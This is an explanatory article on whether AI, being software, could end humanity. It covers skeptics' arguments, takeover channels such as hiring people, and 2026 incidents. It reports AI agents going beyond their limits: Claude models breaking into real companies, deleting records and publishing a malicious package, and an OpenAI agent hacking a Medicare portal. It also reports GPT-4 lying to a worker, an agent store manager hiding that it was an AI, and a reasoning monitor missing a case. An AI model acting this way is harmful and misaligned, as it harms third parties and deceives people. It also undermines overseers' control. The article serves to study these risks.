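# The objection that AI is only software and could not end humanity, and the replies to it

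## The objection and the separate claims inside it

Some people argue that artificial intelligence could not end humanity because it is only software. An AI system, they say, is a computer program with no body or hands, and it runs on machines that people build, power and can always switch off. Critics reply that a program does not need its own body because it can act through people, networks and machines. The two sides have exchanged these arguments since at least the early 2010s. The debate reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone.

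The dispute is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. A hostile AI is one whose goals lead it to act against humanity. It need not hate people. An AI whose only goal was to get more computers would count as hostile if people could not survive its plans. Whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it would be hostile are large, separate questions. People who make the software objection in its purest form assume the answer to both is yes and still question what the system could physically do.

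Extinction, the death of every human being, is different from disempowerment, the permanent loss of human control over the future even if people remain alive. A disaster that killed most people but not all would not count as extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Michael Shermer reproduces in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, covers extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a desirable future. But Bostrom refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might include a surviving AI, so the death of every human is a clearer test.

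### The objection in its public forms

Kyle Munkittrick gave an early and unusually complete version of the objection in *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, a Discover column from around 2011. (The Singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and humans lose control of events.) He was answering the blogger Michael Anissimov, who had warned that an advanced AI might, among other things, remove the atmosphere. Munkittrick noticed that he felt disbelief every time he read about an AI *doing* something. Skynet, the military AI of the Terminator films, could attack humanity only because the armed forces had connected it to the network that controlled the nuclear missiles and to a fleet of robot soldiers. He argued that the same program, if started on a closed network, would stay there. Even if it escaped and infected every other computer, he wrote, it would still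 have no access to physical reality.

Munkittrick next argued that technology cannot work without humans, so an AI that launched all the missiles would wreck the infrastructure that powers it. He thought the scientists who built the AI would be hard to trick into helping it. Tricking a few people would not be enough anyway, he argued, because somebody would have to set up a giant factory, and an economy to support it, that ran without human help. He wrote that there was no need to fret "until we live in an economy that is solely robot labor".

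Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, relies much less on the claim that AI has no hands. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, a March 2017 column in Scientific American, he gave four reasons for doubt. Two were that doomsday would require a long sequence of things to go wrong, and that AI has progressed slowly enough for people to build in checks. On the second point he quoted Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, who asked whether humans would not notice the trouble and start "turning these computers off". The other two were about motive. He argued that people who fear AI are projecting human ambition onto machines, and that a computer would need emotions to want anything. By July 2024, in Skeptic, he had seven reasons, none of which was that an AI has no hands. The first four were again about what an AI would feel or want, so someone who grants for the sake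 of argument that the AI is hostile sets aside more than half of Shermer's case without refuting it. Most of the rest is the claim that people would see the danger coming and have time to act.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in scaling such models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called for a complete shutdown in Time magazine. Skeptics pushed back, and remarks by three of them prompted *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an April 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. (Stuxnet is a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.) The post accuses high-profile skeptics of finding it inconceivable that a hostile superintelligence could end the human race, which is truer of some of the three men than of others. It answers them with a takeover scenario that uses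 only ordinary weapons and robots.

It fits Shermer best. He called the idea of halting AI ridiculous and wrote that, after reading the doomsayers, he did not "see a pathway from AI to extinction".

It hardly fits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson wrote that the causal story from "a GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 training run" to the sudden death of his children had too many gaps for him to fill in. A commenter under *Stuxnet, not Skynet* rightly pointed out that Aaronson was asking about those two models in particular, and asked whether anyone expected them to be vastly superhuman. In the same piece, Aaronson called the case for extreme caution "far from absurd", accepted that advanced AI could eventually require the sort of safeguards that nuclear weapons do, and said that a single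 major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause. He objected partly to the odds as well. He could imagine a story in which GPT-5 caused extinction, but he could equally imagine one in which it saved the world, and he did not see why the first was obviously a thousand times more likely.

The blogger Noah Smith takes a position somewhere in between. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) wrote that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could do so. He listed six ways humanity might die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and asked how a program that only produces text could cause any of them. He conceded that it might talk people into disaster, but replied that cults and despots already do that, and that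 if our safeguards cannot withstand a bad influence, we were going to kill ourselves at some point anyway. His argument covered language models as they stood in early 2023. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do everything a human mind can, "might kill us", but he doubted that it would ever exist or that language models led to it.

Smith has since given up the claim that the program can only talk. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith (2026) still thinks he was right about chatbots, but says he overlooked that computer code is a language too, so a language model can write software and do much more than talk. His main fear now is that a human terrorist will use AI to design dangerous viruses and use automated laboratories to make them. He still holds, for now, that AI cannot act in the physical world on its own. He considers a robot uprising some way off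 because AI will need humans "as its agents in the physical world for years to come".

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and posted on X on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views, and that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at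 more than 10 per cent.

Coxon and Hubinger both feared a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, not the systems that existed that month. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", a remark that IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quoted alongside his posts. Hubinger called the risk from present models low in the reply that NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* printed.

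The following week, a CNN report carried by Scripps News raised the software question directly: how would even the most powerful program kill 8.3 billion people in a decade? Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, answered that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and that nuclear facilities are air-gapped, or separated from the public internet. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, said that a design for a pathogen is far from an actual pathogen. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, but laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare. On the other side, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said the worry was an AI able to "start from almost nothing" and end up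 with its own weapons or something more advanced.

Xing called that sort of answer handwaving, and he has a point, since anyone could defend any conclusion by appealing to methods beyond human imagination. But his own evidence is also limited, because the laws and supply controls he credits have so far faced only human attackers, and nobody knows how well they would work against a planner far better than any human.

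An essayist in the British magazine Prospect rejected the terms of the whole discussion, arguing that reporters had treated people inside the industry as the only experts and that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI already does, such as job displacement and the theft of intellectual property. That may be a fair complaint about newspapers and lawmakers, but it does not settle whether a hostile superintelligence could kill anyone.

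### Six claims under one name

Arguments about priorities should be kept separate from arguments about capability. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to do this by sorting objections to AI risk into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Among the thirteen technical objections, "We can Always just Turn it Off" and "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us" are listed separately and get separate replies. Yampolskiy answers the first by saying that computer viruses are a very weak form of malevolent AI and show why switching off may not be practical. He answers the second by saying that a program with internet access can affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices, infrastructure or DNA synthesis.

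The entries are two sentences long each, and Yampolskiy takes a side in the dispute, likening some skeptics to people who deny climate change. His list of channels makes it plausible that software can affect the physical world, but it does not show that any channel would be enough to kill everyone. He is right to keep the two objections separate, because a robot can have both a body and a working off switch, while a program without a body may have copied itself onto more machines than anyone can find.

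Taken together, the skeptics' statements contain at least six claims.

| Claim | What the skeptic asserts | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a program | Code has no effect outside its own computer | Ordinary software already turns a program's output into outside events |
| It has no hands | Nobody and nothing would do physical work for it | People, networked equipment, robots or laboratories would do the work, knowingly or not |
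| The technology does not exist | A takeover needs inventions such as molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom | Existing weapons and robots, or modest improvements on them, would be enough |
| No weapon kills everyone | Disease, war and famine leave survivors | Some weapon, or several in succession, could reach the last of them |
| We can switch it off | People would notice in time and cut the power | The AI could hide, spread, or make itself too costly to stop |
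| It would die without us | Computers need power, repairs and spare parts, which human workers provide | Machines could take over that work, or the AI would attack regardless |

The claims, if true, offer protection against different outcomes. The claim that no weapon kills everyone concerns only extinction, and it would still be true if an AI killed half of humanity and ruled the other half. If an AI would die without us, and it wants to survive, it has a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needs their labour. That dependence gives it no reason to leave them in charge, and may give it a reason to keep them under control. A reliable off switch would prevent both extinction and AI rule, provided that somebody used it in time.

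How bad disempowerment would be is a separate question, and people who expect it disagree. Smith contrasts catastrophes that would kill us with a future that leaves us "comfortably impotent", which makes him more wistful than frightened. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* is much darker and lists captivity similar to factory farming among the likely outcomes.

The same sentence can also be true of one system and false of another. "It only talks" described the chatbots of early 2023 fairly well, but three years later Smith no longer thought it described language models. Observation can settle claims about current systems, while claims about a superintelligence rest on extrapolation, whichever side makes them. People often wrongly infer from what ChatGPT could not do that no AI could ever do it, or from what a superintelligence might do that this year's product is dangerous. One commenter under *Stuxnet,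 not Skynet* suspected that intelligent people who deny that a smart and malicious AI could kill us are really denying that an AI could be smart, or that it could be malicious. That fits Shermer, whose four reasons concern motive, and Smith in 2023, but not Munkittrick, who explicitly supposed in Discover that the AI goes rogue overnight and still predicted little worse than disrupted communications. Of these skeptics, he comes closest to holding the pure form of the objection.

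### The arithmetic of chains and alternatives

Shermer's first argument in Scientific American comes from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, who wrote in 2014 that a catastrophe requires five things: we succeed in building an AI equal to a human; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself into a superintelligence; it starts to consume resources, by accident or malice; and we fail to pull the plug. Because all five must happen, Winfield concluded that the risk was "not impossible" but improbable.

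Suppose that the links are independent and that each holds with probability *p*. A chain of *n* links then holds with probability *p*ⁿ. With invented numbers, a chain of five links holds with probability of about 0.03 if each link is at 0.5, and about 0.59 if each is at 0.9. It reaches even odds when each link has a probability of about 0.87. So we can conclude very little from the number of steps to doomsday without knowing how likely each step is.

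The number of steps also depends partly on how finely someone divides the scenario. A step with probability 0.5 can be split into two equally likely steps, but each then needs a probability of about 0.71 to keep the total the same. Someone who keeps assigning 0.5 to every smaller step will push the total towards zero just by describing the same scenario in more detail.

Most of Winfield's links concern whether a dangerous superintelligence will ever arise. If one already exists and is hostile, the only link left is whether people fail to pull the plug. A new chain then replaces the old one: the AI must find a way to act physically, have good enough weapons, reach every last person if it is to cause extinction, avoid being switched off, and, if it cares about its own survival, keep running afterwards.

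Critics answer that the first of these links differs from the rest because the AI needs only one physical channel that works. A physical channel is any route by which a program's output becomes a physical event, and Yampolskiy lists his as alternatives, joined by "or". A skeptic could be right that each channel is improbable and still be wrong to conclude that success through any of them is improbable. If *k* independent channels each succeed with probability *q*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With three channels at 0.2 each, again an invented figure, the chance that all fail is 0.8³ = 0.512, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.49.

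This helps the critic with only one link, because having many ways to act does not make a weapon deadlier or an off switch less effective. If one link in the chain above has a probability of 0.49 and the other four stay at 0.5, the probability of the whole chain is still about 0.03. If the other four are at 0.9, it is about 0.32.

Both calculations wrongly assume independence. The correct way to multiply along a chain is to use the probability of each link *given that the earlier ones have held*. An AI that was clever enough to find people to work for it would probably also be good at avoiding shutdown. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is very able, in which case each of the five links holds with probability 0.9, and an even chance that it is not, in which case each holds with probability 0.1. Each link on its own still has a probability of 0.5, but the whole chain now has a probability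 of about 0.30, compared with about 0.03 from simple multiplication. Dependence can also favour the skeptic. Smith argued in 2023 that the first bad thing a rogue program talked people into would put human organisations on their guard, and an early success would then make each later one harder.

Channels depend on one another as well. Digital currency can't move anything by itself, so it is more a way to pay the hired help than a separate channel, and cutting the computer off from the internet closes several channels at once. Suppose that half the time each of the three channels has a 0.4 chance of working, and half the time a common defence blocks them all. Each still averages 0.2, but the chance that at least one works is 0.39, down from 0.49 if they were independent. If they always succeed or fail together, it drops to 0.2. When a common factor pushes all the probabilities in the same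 direction, simple multiplication therefore gives too low a probability for the skeptic's chain, and the critic's formula gives too high a probability that at least one channel works.

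## How a program acts outside its own computer

Someone who calls AI "merely a program" may mean that software has no mind and so cannot decide to do anything. Or they may mean that software only produces text, so even a program with harmful goals could not act on them. These claims need separate replies.

### The argument from lack of mind

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, a columnist for the Irish site TechCentral.ie asked how present-day AI could end humanity. The columnist suggested autonomous weapons or easier design of weapons of mass destruction, and argued that in both cases the problem would be the humans involved. The columnist used "AI" to mean large language models, and argued that they cannot decide to wipe anyone out because they have no mind. The columnist added that they cannot reason and have no memory or mental model of the world.

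William Briggs makes a longer argument for the same conclusion on his blog, wmbriggs. He writes that a computer is a collection of switches, and that one that ticks once a day goes through the same states as one that ticks billions of times a second. Since nobody would call the slow computer alive, he argues, nobody should call the fast one alive either. He also argues that human minds grasp what facts mean, but no physical process can give facts meaning. He concludes that the intellect is not a physical process and that no arrangement of switches will ever have one. In his view, we command what computers do because we make them, and they are dangerous only when bad people use them.

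Anyone who thinks that the brain is a physical system will reject the premise about meaning. But even someone who grants Briggs all of it can still worry. A chess program does not understand that it is playing chess in any sense he would accept, yet it beats every human who plays against it. His own comparison of slow and fast computers supports the same point. Speed may have nothing to do with whether a machine has a mind, but an autopilot that updates once a day will crash the aircraft, while one that updates many times a second can land it.

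Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reply in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous. Its effects depend on what it can do, which actions people allow it to take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. They add that having more resources or staying switched on could help a system with many different tasks, even if nobody gave it those goals, though they don't claim that every capable AI would seek power. In this reply, a "goal" is just the outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, so an AI can be hostile in that sense without having an inner life.

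Harm may not require consciousness, but a successful campaign against humanity would require certain abilities, including reasoning, memory and a model of the world. If language models lacked all three, they could not carry out a long plan against people who were trying to stop it. Part of the columnist's argument is therefore about competence, which observation can test. Memory is the easiest case, because the software around a model can save notes to a file and feed them back to it later. Anthropic describes test runs in 2026 in which its models worked for between 10 and 34 hours on a single task. The models entered companies' systems, which probably matters more to those companies than whether the work counts as reasoning.

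Attacking badly protected websites for a day falls far short of carrying out a plan that lasts for years and defeats every government, and no argument about consciousness could show that a mindless program would succeed at such a plan. A skeptic can deny that it would, but that means denying that a superintelligence could exist. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence exists has already accepted that it is skilled at planning, and can dispute only whether it has inner experience.

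### How text becomes action

The other claim, that a language model only produces text, is literally true. The model takes in text and computes a continuation, one fragment at a time. That computation does not open files, spend money or send messages. Smith's 2023 argument relied on this.

Developers turn such a model into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software. They give the model a list of tools, such as a web search, an email account or a place to run code, with instructions on how to request each one. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, known as a tool call, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces more text, which may contain another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software reaches a limit.

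By 2023, researchers had demonstrated the main methods that let a language model act through other software. Sienicki and Sienicki cite ReAct, which combined written reasoning with actions in a set of test environments, and Toolformer, which trained models to choose outside programs to call and to use the results. They warn that these results show tool use under test conditions, not unlimited autonomy or a reliable ability to run critical infrastructure. Three years later, it is routine for models to alternate between reasoning and action. Models in Anthropic's test runs did this without any human messages in between, for so long that investigators refer to passages of reasoning by the number of the action that follows, such as "action 100".

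A routine errand shows where a program's text output ends and physical action begins. Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to have a signed contract delivered from the front desk to the Leeds office by noon tomorrow.

1. The model produces a tool call that asks the company's address book for the Leeds office. The software looks it up and returns the address.
2. The model produces a request for prices from a courier firm's booking service. Three offers come back, one of which would arrive too late.
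3. The model produces an order for the cheaper of the other two. The software compares the price with a spending limit, attaches the company's account key and sends the order over the internet.
4. The courier firm's computer accepts the order, charges the account and puts the job on a driver's phone. A booking number comes back to the model.
5. The model produces a message that asks the receptionist to hand over the envelope at three o'clock, and the software sends it.
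6. The model produces a sentence telling the manager that the contract is on its way. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

The driver collects the envelope that afternoon, and somebody in Leeds signs for it the next morning. The model only produced text, but the driver would have taken the same route if the manager had telephoned. Courier firms have taken orders by computer for decades, and neither the driver nor the firm's computer needed to check whether a person or a program had placed this one. The delivery is a small counterexample to Munkittrick's claim that an escaped program would have no access to physical reality.

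Seeing the results of its commands matters as much to an AI agent as sending them. If a courier firm rejects a postcode, the model receives the rejection as text, and its next output can correct the postcode or try a different firm. A plan fixed in advance would have failed at that point. This feedback also makes agents harder to predict, because the person who sets the errand does not choose what the agent will try after a refusal.

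### Permissions and credentials

What the model can do on this errand depends on much more than the model itself. If the manager removes the booking tool, the model can only draft an order for a person to place. If she keeps the tool but insists on approving every purchase, the model can't buy anything until she agrees. If she hands over the login for the company's bank, a mistake could empty the account. The model is the same in each case, but its permissions and credentials can differ. Permissions are the rules about which actions the surrounding software will carry out, and credentials are the passwords and keys that other computers accept as proof that a request is legitimate. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of the whole arrangement in which people use a model, and say that a high score on an intelligence test is by itself a poor guide to danger.

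A model with no tools or credentials, however capable, depends entirely on what people do with its words, which partly supports the skeptics. Their point is weaker if the agent can obtain credentials that nobody gave it, so Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what a system has permission to do from what it can bring about. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He wants the network to block every outgoing connection that nobody has approved.

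*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. That seems roughly right for a superintelligence, but it overstates what today's agents can do. A remote worker usually has a bank account, a phone number and a legal identity, while an agent has these only if someone provides them or it finds a substitute.

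### What agents did to real systems in 2026

Anthropic began to review its security tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The six runs made up three incidents. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The instructions also put no limits on where the model could look,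 and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

In one incident, the practice company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. Anthropic later said the model had also deleted records.

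Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in a document belonging to its fictional target to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Registering required a phone number, and the model tried and failed to find money for one before eventually finding a way to register without it. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems, although it had no information about the company when it published the package.

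An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the machine was unrelated to the exercise and stopped.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. On 9 September it withdrew that interpretation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Investigators had by then rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with the evidence altered. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's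 decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

The company now describes two faults, recklessness and reasoning biased towards whatever interpretation allowed the task to continue. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do so on a real network.

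The Australian case is in some ways stronger evidence, because OpenAI had not asked for any hacking. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and first tried, without success, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

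Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had been refusing the agent, which "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and the agent's contact with the other Australian sites, including the Institute's, entirely normal, though the tabled documents suggest that contact was less normal than he said.

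OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not write to the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. It sent the message to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff first looked at it about 36 hours later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese told reporters that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

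Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident involving Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

### How much the incidents prove

Skeptics can explain nearly all of this without supposing that a machine went rogue. The TechCentral.ie columnist, writing about the Hugging Face break-in, blamed appalling information security, from the test environment to "basically, every server in the world", and asked where the air gap had been. Anthropic's evidence supports much of that reading. The company reported in July that the models used basic methods and found no complex vulnerabilities, and it believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Each incident involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and Anthropic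 found no hidden goals or attempts to conceal evidence. The damage consisted of stolen credentials, exposed data and deleted records, and no physical injuries have been reported.

The columnist is probably right about the cause, but the explanation does not support the claim that software cannot reach beyond its own computer. If servers everywhere are badly protected, a hostile AI would find them badly protected too. A skeptic who relies on security has to argue that it will improve before such an AI arrives. It may, since capable models can also help defenders find weaknesses. Misconfiguration does not explain every case either. OpenAI's agent in Australia was doing research that involved using the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test in which it took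 unauthorised actions.

Safeguards give the skeptic's objection some support. Anthropic calculated that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the case as having no real stakes.

This case counts against Briggs's claim that people command the functions of the machines they make. OpenAI told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend", and nobody at the company had written a rule telling an agent to break into a health portal. The agent was still following its programming in the sense that every step was a computation, but that did not protect the people who ran the portal.

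The literal claim that code has no effect outside its own computer is false, because 15 systems ran Claude's package. Munkittrick's claim that a program cannot get out of a closed network is a separate one. Anthropic's tests do not contradict it, because their network was open. OpenAI's models did get out of an environment that was meant to be isolated, but isolation in software is much weaker than having no outside connection. The incidents also provide little evidence about physical harm. All of them ended in other computers, and getting from a computer to a weapon or a factory takes further steps that these agents did not attempt.

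### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some people accept that text can lead to action but doubt that a program without a body could be intelligent enough to threaten anyone. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, trace this view to the idea that symbols have no meaning by themselves. A program could learn that the word "hot" often appears near the word "stove" without connecting either word to anything in the real world. Supporters of embodied cognition think that connection comes from interacting with the world, so they think intelligence requires a body. If they are right, a superintelligence that is only software cannot exist.

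If AI does need a body to become dangerously intelligent, people would train AI systems in robot bodies, and the dangerous system would already be able to act physically. The argument would offer lasting safety only if nobody ever built such robots, if they never became hostile, or if they could not defeat us. The first seems unlikely, because companies are already working on connecting AI to machines. Anthropic, for example, has previewed a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices. The skeptic has already granted hostility. Whether the robots could defeat us depends on weapons, numbers and off switches, not on the kind of training that made them intelligent. Anyone with access to the software could also copy it into another robot or a simulated one.

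Needing robots might still delay an AI, because they are expensive, they break, and people can see how many there are. *If Anyone Builds It* replies that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and that developers already train the programs that control them in accelerated simulations. If so, the delay could be short.

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body. They think it needs grounding, meaning some consistent link between symbols and a reality outside them, and that a digital environment can provide this. They define intelligence as having four things: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and the ability to learn from experience. Motivation requires a way to rank some situations above others, and feedback from outside can supply the ranking. Prediction does not even need grounding, since language models predict human writing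 extremely well from text alone. To understand causes, an agent has to act and see what changes, which the tool-call loop allows. Programs can also learn from experience without a body, as they did when they surpassed people at chess and Go through trial and error.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the definition, as they admit. None of its four items mentions a body, so someone who thinks a feel for physical things is part of intelligence will want a fifth. The game-playing examples are also weaker than they look, because politics and war lack the fixed rules and clear winner of chess and Go.

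Ma and Narayanan also imagine an advanced language model that moves around the internet, keeps files as its memory and writes its own tools. It has to earn a set sum of money in a fixed time, perhaps by selling code fixes or small programs. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep out bots, but contributes no ideas. They take this as a case of intelligence without embodiment. It is a fair example of planning without a body, but the agent still needs a person for some steps.

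They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital world rich and consistent enough to learn from. They accept that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that an agent can achieve its goals in a digital environment without it. That reply is adequate for an agent that sells code, but a hostile AI would have to get fuel, machines and weapons moved through the physical world. If it were bad at judging how these things behave, it would have to rely on someone who was good at it.

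## Paying, persuading and deceiving people into physical work

The most common reply to the claim that an AI has no hands is that people would do the physical work for it. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online catalogue of things a bodiless AI could do, compares it to a dictator, who also could not invade another country alone.

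Dictators and jailed crime bosses show that someone can do great harm through other people, without any physical effort. But both start with followers who know them, have reasons to trust or fear them, and will punish anyone who disobeys. An AI would have to gain such followers or manage without them.

In his Discover column, Munkittrick called it "preposterous" that an AI could fool somebody into releasing it, and complained that philosophers tend to treat hypothetical people as dullards. But he was thinking of the scientists who had built the AI. A courier who has never heard of the AI is much easier to recruit, because the job is real and there is no deception to detect.

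### Ordinary work with a hidden purpose

To hire someone for an errand, an AI needs money, an account with a hiring site and a task that looks harmless. It needs little trust from the worker, since couriers rarely ask why a customer wants a parcel delivered.

OpenAI described an early case in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved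 the puzzle.

GPT-4 had human help in this story, though people often retell it as if the model had acted alone. The testers suggested TaskRabbit, and because the model could not use a web browser, a person carried out its instructions on the site and told it what happened. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at gathering resources and copying itself without help. The episode is good evidence that the model could produce a lie that satisfied one worker doing a small job, but it does little to show that the model could have found and hired that worker by itself.

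Three years later, in February 2026, a website called RentAHuman opened, where AI agents advertise jobs for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job posts publicly visible there on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software rather than the ordinary web page. The median pay was $25 per worker, and 14 jobs required someone to be physically present at a particular place. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, reprints a post in which an agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

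Other jobs were more like those a hostile AI might post. One automated system posted seven jobs for workers to call a public library and send what they learned to an address where software collected the results. Another post was for someone to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face. People who took these jobs would not know what the information or the meeting was for.

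Workers could not tell whether a person or a program had hired them, because the site labelled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 from the software channels. The researchers could not always tell either. They found signs of automation, such as an account that posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, but a person can also use a software channel or write a program that posts in bulk. The number of jobs that an AI agent decided to offer may therefore be far lower than 99.

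The site also filled very few of its vacancies. Mehta and Deshkumar give two different totals for the places filled, but both are under 3 per cent of the 12,049 on offer. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but the JURIST writer had signed up mostly out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. When he hesitated over an AI agent's offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

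A superintelligence would presumably write better job advertisements and pester people less. It could also skip RentAHuman and hire couriers and contractors through the ordinary market, which is much larger and works. Money is a more serious obstacle. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 could not find enough money to pay for a phone number. A more capable AI might earn or steal what it needed, but payments leave records that a bank or the police can follow.

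### Agents as employers

A physical project larger than a single errand needs someone to recruit a team and keep it working. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, handed over to an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by telephone, offering some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that disclosing this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates" and put off good ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two people, while Pirate Wires reports three.

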